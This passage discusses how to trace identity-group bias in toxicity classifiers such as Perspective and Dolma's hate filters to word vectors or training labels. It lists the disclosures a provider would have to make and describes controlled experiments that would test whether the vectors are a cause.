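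People inside a company can run more controlled comparisons. Lees and colleagues fine-tuned the Charformer and mT5, a multilingual model that uses subword tokens, on the same labelled data, and the Charformer did better on more combinations of identity group and language. The labels can't explain this difference, since both models were trained on the same ones. But the models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining text, so the comparison doesn't show whether the way they represent words caused it.

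### What a provider would have to disclose or rerun

Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to have fixed versions and open weights, training data and annotation guidelines, so that outsiders can trace a disparity to its source. For word vectors, a provider would have to be more specific and disclose:

- the exact vector file, or the fact that the classifier learned its vectors from the labelled data
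- whether training froze or fine-tuned the vectors, and what the system does with unknown words
- how often each identity term occurs in toxic and in harmless training comments
- the threshold and any adjustment of the scores

Disclosure would narrow down the explanations. For example, pretrained vectors can't be responsible for the errors of a classifier that never used them. If a classifier did use them, the provider would have to test their effect by running a version of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiment on its own system, strengthening and weakening one group's association with abuse in the vectors and changing nothing else. It would train each version of the classifier several times to measure how much the gap varies by chance, and choose thresholds that give every version the same overall false positive rate. If the false positive rate on harmless comments about the group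 then rose and fell with the association, the vectors would be a cause.

Only Jigsaw can run this test on Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to release the model versions and annotation guidelines before they become inaccessible. Dolma's filters are much easier to test because the Jigsaw comments and the fastText software are public, and Soldaini and colleagues have released their toolkit. Anyone could train the hate filter once from random vectors and once from a pretrained set, adjust the thresholds so that both versions delete the same share of sentences, and count how many harmless sentences about each group each one deletes.
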